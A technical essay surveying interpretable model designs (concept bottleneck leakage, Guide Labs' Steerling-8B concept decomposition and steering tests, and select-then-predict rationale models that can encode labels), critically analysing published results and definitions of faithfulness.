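Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. With enough concepts, the head's weights $W_f$ can make $W$ equal to the classifier that would have worked best on the hidden state directly, so the concepts in between hardly matter. Tapli and colleagues built such models for a 100-class image benchmark using random strings of letters as concepts, and again using vocabulary from Roman law. Both versions were more than 85% accurate, compared with 91% for a classifier that read the hidden state directly.

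To fix this, they add a non-linear step to the map so that the two matrices no longer merge. Accuracy then fell by roughly 25 points when random strings replaced sensible concepts, from about 85% to around 60%, but guessing would give only 1%. Mahinpei and colleagues' backbone was also non-linear, and it leaked information too. Non-linearity makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts, but accuracy is still not good evidence for them.

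The algebra also doesn't show that a linear map gets concepts wrong. A linear map can detect black wings well, but high accuracy is not evidence that it does.

Schmalwasser and colleagues, whose random concepts appeared earlier, therefore recommend checking the map from images to concepts directly and ignoring the final answer. They call a map faithful if its average concept error is as small as possible on the images people will use the model for. A map can fail this test even without leakage. For example, a map that learned "striped" from photos of fabric may not recognise stripes on a bird. They derive an upper limit on the resulting error that grows with the difference between the training images and the images in use, and they estimate that difference by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. When a vision-language model supplies the labels, consistent mistakes are the main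 problem, because random ones tend to cancel out. If the labeller reports "clouds" every time it sees sky, the map learns to do the same. In experiments that included an artificial dataset with known concepts, these measures detected failures that accuracy missed.

This test is stricter than accuracy on the final task, but it still checks outputs, so the water backbone would count as faithful wherever black-winged birds are always on water.

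### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote the locality study with Raman, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that most of this literature is wrong to treat leakage as a defect to eliminate. He reasons that concept sets are almost never complete, because labels are costly and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. A set is complete if the image adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known, or $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. For example, a list of animal features without "scales" won't reliably identify reptiles.

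If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage has to be less accurate, because the missing information cannot reach the head. People who need accurate predictions will then choose an ordinary network without concepts. A designer who wants people to use concept models must therefore let the missing information through and decide where it should go.

Espinosa Zarlenga splits what the model stores for each concept into the part that a correction overwrites and a remainder $R$, and calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the remainder carries everything the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts, $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. Localization means that the concept's own information about the answer is in the part that gets overwritten. Leakage through the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 for black wings isn't benign, because correcting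 the activation erases that difference. A separate, unnamed unit that distinguishes cormorants from crows would survive the correction.

To encourage this, he adds a third loss, which measures the prediction error after every concept is set to its true value. The head then has to use the concepts as someone making corrections would expect, and the backbone has to store any extra information where corrections won't destroy it.

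He tested the idea on the bird photos with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained model, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the extra loss and 500 unnamed units beside the 22 concepts identified 73.3%. It detected the concepts about equally well, scoring 93.7 against 93.9 out of 100, and it stayed more accurate as corrections accumulated. Without the extra loss, several leaky models hardly improved when someone corrected their concepts, and some got worse. The loss also worked on a network with no concept labels attached to its units. After training, setting 22 chosen units to the true labels improved the network's predictions, and those units tracked the concepts fairly well. The results were similar on four other tasks, although one also required randomly switching off most of the unnamed units during training.

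Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the leaky model used its concepts differently. For each species, he compared the five units with the largest weights in the two heads. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, although the leaky model had 522 units. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.45. He concludes that people who call the independent model interpretable have little reason not to call the leaky one interpretable too. In his view, critics who say leakage harms interpretability should name a measurable property it harms. He considers a model's response to corrections the best available test of whether it uses concepts properly.

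Much of this is persuasive. If the set of concepts is incomplete, the model must either lose accuracy or let other information in, and an openly unnamed channel is better than information hidden under the name "black wing". In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the "tumour grade" activation also encodes the spread, a doctor who corrects the grade erases that information too. With a separate channel, the doctor could correct the grade without erasing that information, and could see that part of the recommendation came from something unnamed.

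The 500 extra units contribute to the same sum, so the logit is still an exact total, but the unnamed part of it could be large. Comparing the top five weights doesn't show how large, because hundreds of small terms can outweigh five big ones. The 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that the extra units often affect the outcome. The language model Steerling-8B also has a substantial unnamed remainder.

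Corrections are also a less reliable test than they seem. Parisini and colleagues studied models that store two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction determines which one the model uses. On two of five datasets, the vector that matched the truth carried more information about the answer than the other. Correcting such a model helps partly because it supplies this extra information, so the model looks more responsive to the concept than it is. They conclude that a bad response to corrections proves leakage, but a good one doesn't rule it out.

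Like the edits to the toy classifiers, a correction is applied after the backbone, so the water backbone passes easily. On the meadow photo, raising its "black wing" activation from 0.1 back to 0.8 brings the logit back from 0.5 to 1.9, as it should. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that wrong cues of this kind are a legitimate worry, but he considers them a problem for neural networks in general and leaves them out of his argument.

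### Hard and independent bottlenecks

The simplest fix for leakage is to round each activation to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head, which makes the bottleneck "hard". In the example with cormorants and crows, 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, and the hidden difference disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test of rounding on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. A model with unrounded activations was still highly accurate, but rounding reduced the accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for models that combined rounding with independent training.

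Independent training also helps, because the head learns from the true labels. Its weights therefore describe how the labelled concepts relate to the classes and don't depend on quirks in the activations. This combination is the most trustworthy available for someone who wants to know how the model gets from concepts to a species, but it reduces accuracy, modestly with a full set of concepts and severely with 22.

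Rounding doesn't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful. When Mahinpei and colleagues used the true yes-or-no labels for their 100 random boundaries, the head still distinguished odd from even with 78% accuracy. This isn't leakage by Parisini and colleagues' definition, since the labels themselves carry the information, but it does mean that a hard model can predict well from concepts that no person would recognise. Rounding also removes a warning. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if unrounded activations predict much better than rounded ones, the developer may have chosen the wrong concepts for the task.

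Neither measure changes what the backbone responds to. Independent and sequential models have the same backbone, trained in the same way, and the saliency maps for independent models missed the leg too. Rounding keeps only whether each concept is predicted present or absent. If the two toy classifiers round at 0.5, both predict a black wing and no long beak for the lake photo, and both give "cormorant" a logit of 2, even though one of them is still responding to the water.

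## Steerling-8B: an exact concept decomposition in a language model

The bird models used 112 concepts to choose among 200 species. A language model has to predict text on any subject, which takes more concepts than anyone could write out by hand. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, instead combines tens of thousands of automatically labelled concepts with a large unnamed channel. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says the model can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts a person can understand and to its training data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), published in June, gives the technical details.

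Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in blanks, whereas most language models write from left to right. In training, a mask token replaces a random selection of the tokens in a text, and the model has to predict the originals. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the August version of the same report, describes how the model writes an answer in the report's benchmark tests. The model starts with a block of 64 masks, computes logits for all of them, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats until no masks are left.

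### The concept module

The concept module, which holds about 4% of the model's parameters, sits between the 32-layer backbone and the final linear layer. At each position, it takes the hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, and computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 labelled concepts. It does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model learned without being given names.

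Every concept also has a direction, a learned vector of the same length as $h$. Write $a_i$ and $K_i$ for the activation and direction of labelled concept $i$, and $b_j$ and $U_j$ for those of unlabelled concept $j$. The module computes

$$k = \sum_i a_i K_i, \qquad u = \sum_j b_j U_j, \qquad e = h - k - u,$$

where $e$ is the remainder. It then adds the three parts together and passes the sum to the final layer. For an output token with weights $w$, the logit is

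$$\ell = w \cdot k + w \cdot u + w \cdot e .$$

Labelled concept $i$ contributes $a_i\,(w \cdot K_i)$ to a logit, and the logit is exactly the sum of all the concept contributions and the remainder. After a second stage of training, which Guide Labs calls mid-training, only the 32 most active labelled concepts and the 128 most active unlabelled ones enter the sum at each position. Each logit therefore has at most 160 concept contributions.

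The labels come from other language models. Guide Labs used one to write short tags for 44 million passages, then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters. It discarded the incoherent clusters, used the same model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

Guide Labs tested the concept names with human annotators. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept's passages. In 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that the words were incoherent. In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well various names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other annotators. This is decent evidence that the names suit the passages, but the tests didn't involve the model's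 activations.

Each label applies to a passage as a whole, so training can't require a high activation at any particular token. It uses the probability that the concept appears at least once,

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - a_{i,t}),$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of concept $i$ at token $t$. One token with an activation of 0.75 satisfies this as well as two tokens with 0.5 each. Three other losses reward correct predictions of the masked tokens, train the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones miss, and discourage the two groups from carrying the same information.

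### A question about savings

Guide Labs illustrates the result with the question "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" The model answers that this is not an easy choice and recommends diversifying. For one passage of the answer, the top concepts were:

| Contribution | Concept |
|---|---|
| 0.017 | Risk and Danger |
| 0.011 | Investing and Capital Markets |
| 0.0094 | Retail Speculative Trading |
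| 0.0085 | Small Number Representations |
| 0.0064 | Second-Person Address |

Guide Labs scores a concept for a passage by adding up its contributions to the logits of the tokens the model chose. The list looks sensible, since the question is about investing and contains the word "one". But the five scores don't show what share of the logits these concepts account for, because they are listed without a total or the remainder's contribution.

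The list also doesn't explain the more specific choices. The answer warns that people with all their money in one stock face "systemic risk". In finance, that term means a danger to the whole system, which is nearly the opposite of the danger of relying on one company. "Risk and Danger" would presumably support the right term as well as the wrong one, so it can't explain why the model produced the wrong one.

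It is also difficult to treat the concepts as reasons because the training labels describe whole passages, including the words the model has to predict. A high activation for "Risk and Danger" could mean that the backbone has already determined that the model will write about risk. In that case, the concept is a good summary of what the model is about to write but does little to explain why.

### Editing a concept

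In an appendix, Guide Labs remarks that the recombined state equals $h$ "identically", since $k + u + (h - k - u) = h$. The final layer therefore receives exactly the hidden state that the backbone produced, and deleting the concept module after training would not change the model's predictions. The decomposition is exact because subtraction defines the remainder, so any set of directions would also give an exact decomposition.

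The module does affect the backbone during training. Guide Labs randomly zeroes part of the remainder, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% in mid-training, so the model has to predict with some of it missing. This pushes the backbone towards hidden states that the concepts can largely rebuild.

The identity also affects what an edit does. Suppose someone changes the activation of concept $i$ by $\delta$, which changes $k$ by $\delta K_i$. If the remainder keeps its old value, the logit changes by $\delta\,(w \cdot K_i)$, as the list of contributions predicts. If the module recomputes the remainder from its definition, $e$ changes by $-\delta K_i$, the two changes cancel, and the logit stays the same. With invented numbers for the token "risk":

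| | "Risk and Danger" | Other labelled concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Remainder | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1.8 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Concept set to zero, remainder held fixed | 0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| Concept set to zero, remainder recomputed | 0 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 7.0 |

Holding the remainder fixed is a sensible convention, because edits would otherwise do nothing. The contribution of 1.8 is a direct effect that depends on this convention.

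Even with the remainder fixed, the formula covers only the logits at one prediction step. Lowering the logit for "risk" by 1.8 may not make the word less likely, because the same edit could lower the logits for "danger" and "loss" by more. If the edit changes which token fills a mask, the backbone receives different text at the next step and computes new hidden states, with new activations and a new remainder. Finding out how the rest of the answer changes requires running the model. Guide Labs is careful to say that a user can verify "the immediate logit-level effect" of an edit.

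### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Guide Labs defines inherent interpretability relative to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of interventions. It sets five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how much an intervention will change the logit, to within a chosen tolerance.
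3. Validity: the interventions put the model into states that its training covered.
4. Interpretation: each label accurately describes what its variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The company calls the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. Leakage violates the fourth. In the company's example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, so the label is incomplete even though the variable's numerical contribution is correct.

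Guide Labs describes inherent interpretability as a guarantee about specified questions, which doesn't extend to every neuron or attention head. It states alongside the definition that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

Even a module with meaningless labels would satisfy nativeness and agreement, as long as subtraction defines the remainder and edits hold it fixed. Guide Labs warns that if the remainder accounts for most of the model's output, the decomposition is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". The case for Steerling-8B therefore rests mostly on coverage and interpretation.

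Interpretation is also the condition that the water backbone would fail. None of the five conditions requires explaining how the backbone computes the variables.

### How much of the logit has a name

Guide Labs measures coverage with a score called concept contribution,

$$\frac{|w \cdot k| + |w \cdot u|}{|w \cdot k| + |w \cdot u| + |w \cdot e|},$$

averaged over many predictions. Steerling-8B scored 0.851 after the first stage of training and 0.876 after mid-training. Madsen and colleagues report 0.893 after a final stage that taught it to follow instructions.

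This score counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. In the invented example for "risk", the labelled concepts contribute 2.5, the unlabelled ones 3.5 and the remainder 1.0. The score is 0.86, close to the real model's 0.876, but only 36% of the logit comes from labelled concepts. The labelled share could be much higher or lower with the same score.

The absolute values can also mislead. If the labelled concepts contribute 6, the unlabelled ones −5 and the remainder 1, the score is 0.92, but the remainder supplies half of the logit of 2 because the two groups of concepts mostly cancel out. The training loss that discourages overlap between the groups should make this less common. That loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in mid-training but rose to 2.863 after instruction training, which Madsen and colleagues interpret as more overlap.

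The score also depends on how much memory the designers allow. Storing a separate direction for each of the 101,196 unlabelled concepts would take a lot of memory, so Guide Labs builds them all from 256 shared directions. As a result, $u$ can vary in only 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, however many unlabelled concepts are active. In a test on a smaller model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, sharing directions lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to about 0.80 without affecting the model's abilities.

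Guide Labs tested the same smaller model without a remainder. Concept contribution rose to 1.0 automatically, since nothing else fed the final layer. But the model got much worse at predicting text. Its accuracy fell from 36% to about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance. Guide Labs kept the remainder, partly because it didn't know how much this drop in performance would grow in a larger model.

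This makes some of Guide Labs' other descriptions hard to accept. Its documentation for the model's code calls the remainder a "small correction term". *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, its post about the architecture, says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The remainder may well be small on average, but the smaller model needed it, and predictions also pass through unlabelled concepts that nobody has interpreted.

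A language model can have an exact concept layer without a remainder of this kind. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues adapt existing language models to one dataset at a time to produce CB-LLMs. Each dataset has its own concepts, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. Their text generator has units for the named concepts and other units without names, and a training loss discourages the unnamed units from carrying information about the named concepts. The final layer takes only these two groups of units as input, so no remainder can cancel an edit. The main drawback is the limited range of concepts, which Guide Labs considers far too narrow for a model that has to handle web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers.

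### Whether the labels fit

To test the labels, Guide Labs found the tokens whose logits each concept's direction raises the most. Another language model then rated how well those tokens match the concept's name and description, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.73 after the first stage of training, 3.77 after mid-training and 3.81 after instruction training. The first score is the most informative because nothing in the first stage directly rewarded a match, while mid-training included exercises that did.

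An experiment on the smaller model shows how easily labels can fail to match their concepts. In teacher forcing, training sometimes replaces the model's own activations with the correct labels, so that the final layer learns what each concept is supposed to mean. Guide Labs first did this every time, then reduced the rate to either 50% or zero. The match between tokens and labels rose to about 3.7 at a rate of 50% but stalled near 2.6 at zero.

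The two models predicted text equally well and both had exact decompositions, so neither performance nor arithmetic gave a reason to prefer one set of labels to the other. The difference between the labels was probably caused by leakage, which the substitution limits. When Guide Labs reduced the substitution rate to zero during the full model's mid-training, the labels didn't deteriorate, so the substitution may matter most while the model is first learning its concepts.

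This rating covers only the words a concept promotes. It doesn't test whether the concept's activation rises when the concept is present in the text. Guide Labs separately reports how well the activations predict the labels of new passages, with an average error of 0.002. A low average is easy to get because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. On held-out text, the labelling network assigned about eight concepts per passage. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 8 in 33,732, would have an average error of roughly 0.0023. This comparison is rough and assumes that the reported figure is an average per concept, but it suggests that 0.002 is weak evidence of accurate detection.

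Guide Labs also trained a range of small models and found that all four of its measures (coverage, label match, detection error and overlap) improved with more computing power. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the improvement to larger models, which keep concepts more distinct, and to more training data, which brings concepts closer to human labels. The company concludes that models become easier to understand as they grow. But all four measures describe the concept module, whose share of the parameters shrinks from 4% at Steerling-8B's size to less than 1% in the largest models. The scores could keep improving while a growing share of the computation takes place before the concept module, where the explanation begins.

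### Steering tests

If concepts play the role their labels suggest, strengthening one should make the model write about it. Guide Labs tests this by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states in every backbone layer from a chosen one onward. It adds the direction only at masked positions, which helps preserve text quality, according to Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models*.

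This intervention acts earlier than editing an activation, so the later layers and the concept module can all respond to it. The tests used 72 randomly chosen concepts. For each one, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and another language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

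| Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after first stage | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after first stage | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after first stage | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the first stage, steering produced more of the concept than a prompt did, but the writing was considerably worse, so prompting scored better overall. About a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly Guide Labs injected their directions. These concepts tended to be less frequent.

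Guide Labs' explanation is that the model had not been trained with injected directions and had no way to respond to them. The company therefore added four short phases to mid-training in which it injected directions and trained the model to raise the matching activation and favour words typical of the concept. The overall score rose to 1.148, just below the earlier score for prompting.

Some of this gain came from extra training rather than from practising injection. In a shorter comparison, extra training without the injection phases raised the overall score from 1.020 to 1.088, and adding the phases raised it to 1.189. The phases mostly improved text quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244.

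Guide Labs describes a concept's direction as one "the model already relies on", but the model relies on it at the end, where the direction converts the concept's activation into logits. A separate small network reads the hidden state and computes how active the concept is. The first stage didn't require that network to respond to the same direction, or earlier layers to represent the concept with it. A third of the concepts failed the test after that stage, evidently because their output directions were not signals for them within the backbone. Rare concepts may also have had poorly trained detectors, and the test can't separate these explanations. Mid-training trained the model to respond to the directions, which makes them better controls but doesn't show that the backbone used them before.

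If an injected vector $v$ reaches the concept module without changing any activation, the decomposition assigns its entire effect to the remainder $e$. The terms $k$ and $u$ stay the same, $e$ increases by $v$, and the logit changes by $w \cdot v$. Someone could therefore inject the finance direction and cause the model to write about finance, while the decomposition attributed none of that change to the finance concept.

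Suppressing a concept also takes more than setting its activation to zero. Guide Labs pushes the hidden states away from the concept's direction and separately lowers the logits of words that the direction makes more likely. Plain subtraction had the side effect of raising the logits of words that the direction makes less likely. For a concept about academic publishing, these included "problem" and "breakpoints".

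### From the prompt to the answer

The concept list starts at the last hidden state. To connect the output to the prompt, Guide Labs uses Integrated Gradients, which gives each input token a score. The method needs a baseline that represents the absence of information, and here the baseline is the mask token. It replaces each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input, with the mask's embedding, then moves back to the original in $S$ small steps. At each step, it measures how sensitive the logit is to the embedding. If $T_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $T_{\text{mask}}$ that of the mask, and $\nabla_i\,\ell^{(s)}$ the gradient of the logit at step $s$, the score is

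$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (T_i - T_{\text{mask}}) \cdot \nabla_i\,\ell^{(s)} .$$

When all the tokens move together, as in the standard method, the scores add up to the difference between the logits for the real prompt and a fully masked one, apart from a small error from using a finite number of steps.

The mask is a better baseline than the usual choices, such as a vector of zeros. An ordinary language model never learns to treat a zero vector as missing information, whereas Steerling-8B was trained on masks throughout its training. However, each token in training was either masked or intact, and the steps between the two use blends that did not occur in training. Guide Labs therefore overstates the advantage when it says that the whole path consists of states the model trained on.

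The scores also don't measure what Guide Labs sets out to measure, which is how much the logit would change if a token were absent. Suppose a logit rises by 1 only if the prompt contains both "all" and "one". If the logit depends on the product of how far the two words have moved from the mask, Integrated Gradients gives each word a score of 0.5. The scores correctly add up to 1, but masking either word would lower the logit by 1, not 0.5. Masking one token at a time would measure this effect directly and would keep the model on inputs like those it was trained on. The more general limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for such scores also apply here.

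In the savings example, the user gets one list linking words in the prompt to the answer and another linking concepts to the answer, but neither links the prompt to the concepts. The lists therefore don't show whether "all my savings", "stock" or the general form of a request for advice activated "Risk and Danger". The same method could score each word's effect on a concept's activation, but Guide Labs applies it to the logits.

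A third list shows passages from the training data that resemble the answer. Guide Labs says this list comes from a search for similar text and doesn't identify which passages caused the model to give that answer.

### Training on the explanation

In a LessWrong comment headed *Steerling-8B*, part of *simulus shortform*, simulus objects that Guide Labs trains the activations to match labels and then presents the same activations as an explanation. simulus calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to check it. Such training could make a model look interpretable even if the listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

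Guide Labs responds to doubts like this by saying that the concepts feed the output directly. An explanation written by a separate system could play no part in producing the output, but here each concept is a term in the sum that gives the logit. With the remainder fixed, changing a concept with a large contribution changes the logit, so the objection fails if it means that the concepts are disconnected from the output.

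A weaker version of this concern remains. The loss for matching labels also trains the backbone, which could learn to produce the expected labels alongside whatever computation actually determines its predictions. Since the recombined state is just $h$, the final layer would receive the results of that computation whether or not the concepts described it well. Randomly zeroing the remainder discourages this by rewarding useful predictions from the concepts. But it also rewards predictions that rely on the unlabelled concepts, and it doesn't ensure that the labels are correct.

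The steering tests can't settle this either, because they start from a concept's direction and examine its downstream effects. The water backbone's reliance on the background became visible only when the cormorant was moved to a meadow. An equivalent test for Steerling-8B would rewrite prompts to separate a concept from its usual wording. For example, a prompt could describe a dangerous investment without any of the vocabulary of risk, to test whether "Risk and Danger" still activates.

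## Models that select a few words and predict only from those

Steerling-8B's explanations depend on whether the concepts are named correctly and on how much of the logit is in the remainder. A select-then-predict model avoids both problems. Its explanation is a few words copied from the input, so there are no concepts to name, and the part of the model that makes the prediction receives only those words.

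Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. One network, the selector, takes a whole text as input and decides which words to keep. The kept words form the rationale. A second network, the predictor, receives only the rationale and predicts, say, how many stars a reviewer gave. Nobody labels the words that the selector should keep. Instead, the two networks train together to minimize

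$$(\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| ,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted rating, $y$ is the true one, and $z_t$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it. The second term penalizes long rationales, and the third penalizes scattered ones.

The main test used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. An attention model, which weights words instead of dropping them, scored 81%. These scores show that the selector finds the right topic, but not how the model makes its predictions.

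*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) repeats the usual argument for the design, that the selected words must be responsible for the classification because the classifier uses only them. The classifier does use only those words, by construction. If the selection stays the same, changing a dropped word can't change the output, so dropped words have zero direct effect. But the selector receives every word, and changing a dropped word can change which words it keeps, so a dropped word can have a large total effect.

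### A comma for praise, a full stop for complaints

Suppose every review in a collection contains at least one comma and one full stop, and the selector has learned to classify the reviews perfectly. It keeps a single comma if the review is positive and a single full stop if it is negative. The predictor only has to learn which mark goes with which label.

| Review | Rationale | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
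| Thick foam, and it smells of fresh bread. | , | Positive |
| Thick foam, and it smells of wet cardboard. | . | Negative |

The predictor is always right, and the rationale contains everything it used. But the rationale for the second prediction is only a full stop. Replacing "wet cardboard" with "fresh bread" reverses the prediction. Neither phrase reaches the predictor, so the selector alone classified the beer.

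The training objective even favours this arrangement. Keeping the comma adds a penalty of $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, whereas keeping "fresh bread" adds $2\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$ and can't make the prediction any more accurate.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define this failure in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A rationale encodes the label if the selector's choice of these words adds information about the label beyond what the words themselves provide. For example, if half the reviews are positive, knowing that a review contains a comma leaves the probability of "positive" at 50%, but knowing that the selector kept the comma raises it to 100%. Encoding is the counterpart of leakage in concept activations.

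The selected words can be a code for the answer and still look like a reasonable explanation. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a selector that first classifies the full text and then keeps the three most positive or most negative words to match. "Stale", "flat" and "awful" would seem reasonable to a reader, but an opaque network had already classified the text before selecting them. They compare the rationale to the hidden state that enters a classifier's last layer. People rarely accept that hidden state as an explanation because a black-box network produced it, and the rationale occupies the same place in the model.

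The predictor uses only the selected words, so the rationale leaves no remainder. Anyone can read these words, and they need no labels. The comparison therefore isolates the problem of explaining how the words were chosen, which remains unsolved.

### Codes in trained models

The clearest evidence that networks learn such codes comes from images. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together, to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel, and it was 96.0% accurate. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit that well, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position, because there are 784 positions and only ten digits. The paper also proves that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under the usual training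 objective never selects more than one feature.

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the source of the punctuation example, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave a text selector an extra input, the label that another classifier had predicted from the full review. The predictor was then 87.0% accurate with rationales of about eight words, compared with 87.1% for a classifier that read everything. A separate classifier trained only on the dropped words was 85.8% accurate, compared with 83.1% when words were dropped at random. The selector had therefore left nearly all the evidence in the words it dropped, which is hard to explain unless the rationales were partly a code.

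Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector can create such a correlation even when the data contain no misleading patterns. In one example, which they admit is cherry-picked, a trained model selects only a full stop as its rationale for a positive beer review. In a broader test, they trained a selector to keep a random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments was about 95% accurate on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews was about 58% accurate on the same fragments. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may mostly have memorized its training examples. The second had never trained on fragments, which could also have lowered its score.

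*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) tested whether the positions of the kept words reveal a model's decision. Given only those positions, a new classifier predicted the decisions of a model of Lei and colleagues' type 69% of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, and 41% of the time on news articles with four topics. The paper notes that this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the positions. The positions could differ with the decision for another reason, for example if unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end.

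A selector can also omit a reason from the rationale without encoding the whole answer. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the most informative next input. If the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant image and pass on only that image. The predictor does use the image, but the rationale leaves out troponin. On artificial data with a feature like this, jointly trained methods selected the feature in only 24 to 62% of cases, although it mattered in every one.

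### Why people misread highlighted words

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people see intentions behind highlighted words. Readers may take the highlights as a summary made before reaching a decision, or as evidence picked to support a decision already made. The name "select-then-predict" suggests a summary. But nothing in the training stops the selector from making a hidden prediction first, in which case the model predicts, selects and predicts again.

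One of their invented examples is a favourable review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer was disappointed only that the film was so short. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Its selector, trained to imitate human highlighting, selects "disappointed". The reader sees what looks like an understandable mistake about that word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the prediction.

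People also find it hard to predict what a selector will do. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story". When the prediction stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 23% of cases for one model and 34% for another. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten examples and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is close to chance. This shows that seeing the selectors' output doesn't teach people how they work, but it doesn't show that the selectors were using codes.

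Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. A predictor first decides from the full text, and a selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision. These highlights are presented as evidence for the decision, and accuracy doesn't drop. However, the original guarantee is lost, because the decision may have depended on any word in the text. Many different sets of words could also lead to the same decision.

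### Adversaries and attackers

Yu and colleagues add a third network, trained to predict the label from the dropped words. The selector is penalized unless this adversary does worse than the predictor by a set margin. The punctuation code would fail because the adversary could predict the label from "wet cardboard", which is among the dropped words. When they added the adversary to the selector that received a predicted label, accuracy from the dropped words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy from the rationale fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%.

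Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can get around this by keeping "wet cardboard" and the full stop together. The rest of the review then contains little that the adversary can use, and the rationale looks sensible. But the predictor may still rely on the full stop as a code, which is harder to notice alongside the additional words.

Liu and colleagues instead train an attacker to select words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor relied on the punctuation code, the attacker would select the full stop from a positive review. Further training pushes the predictor towards 50% on such selections, which makes the code useless. In all nine comparisons on beer reviews, this increased the overlap between the model's selected words and those people had highlighted, by up to 9 points out of 100.

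This remedy is designed to leave real opinion words unaffected. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor should still learn to treat positive words as positive, as long as they are more common in positive reviews. A selector that first predicts the label and then picks three words to match could therefore survive the attack, and its words would probably also overlap well with human highlighting.

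### Predictors trained on random subsets

A code works only if the predictor learns what the selector's choices mean. Jethani and colleagues prevent this by training a separate model, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being kept. Random selection keeps commas as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, so a lone comma would leave EVAL-X's prediction at 50%. When EVAL-X classified digits from the single pixels that L2X had selected, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing.

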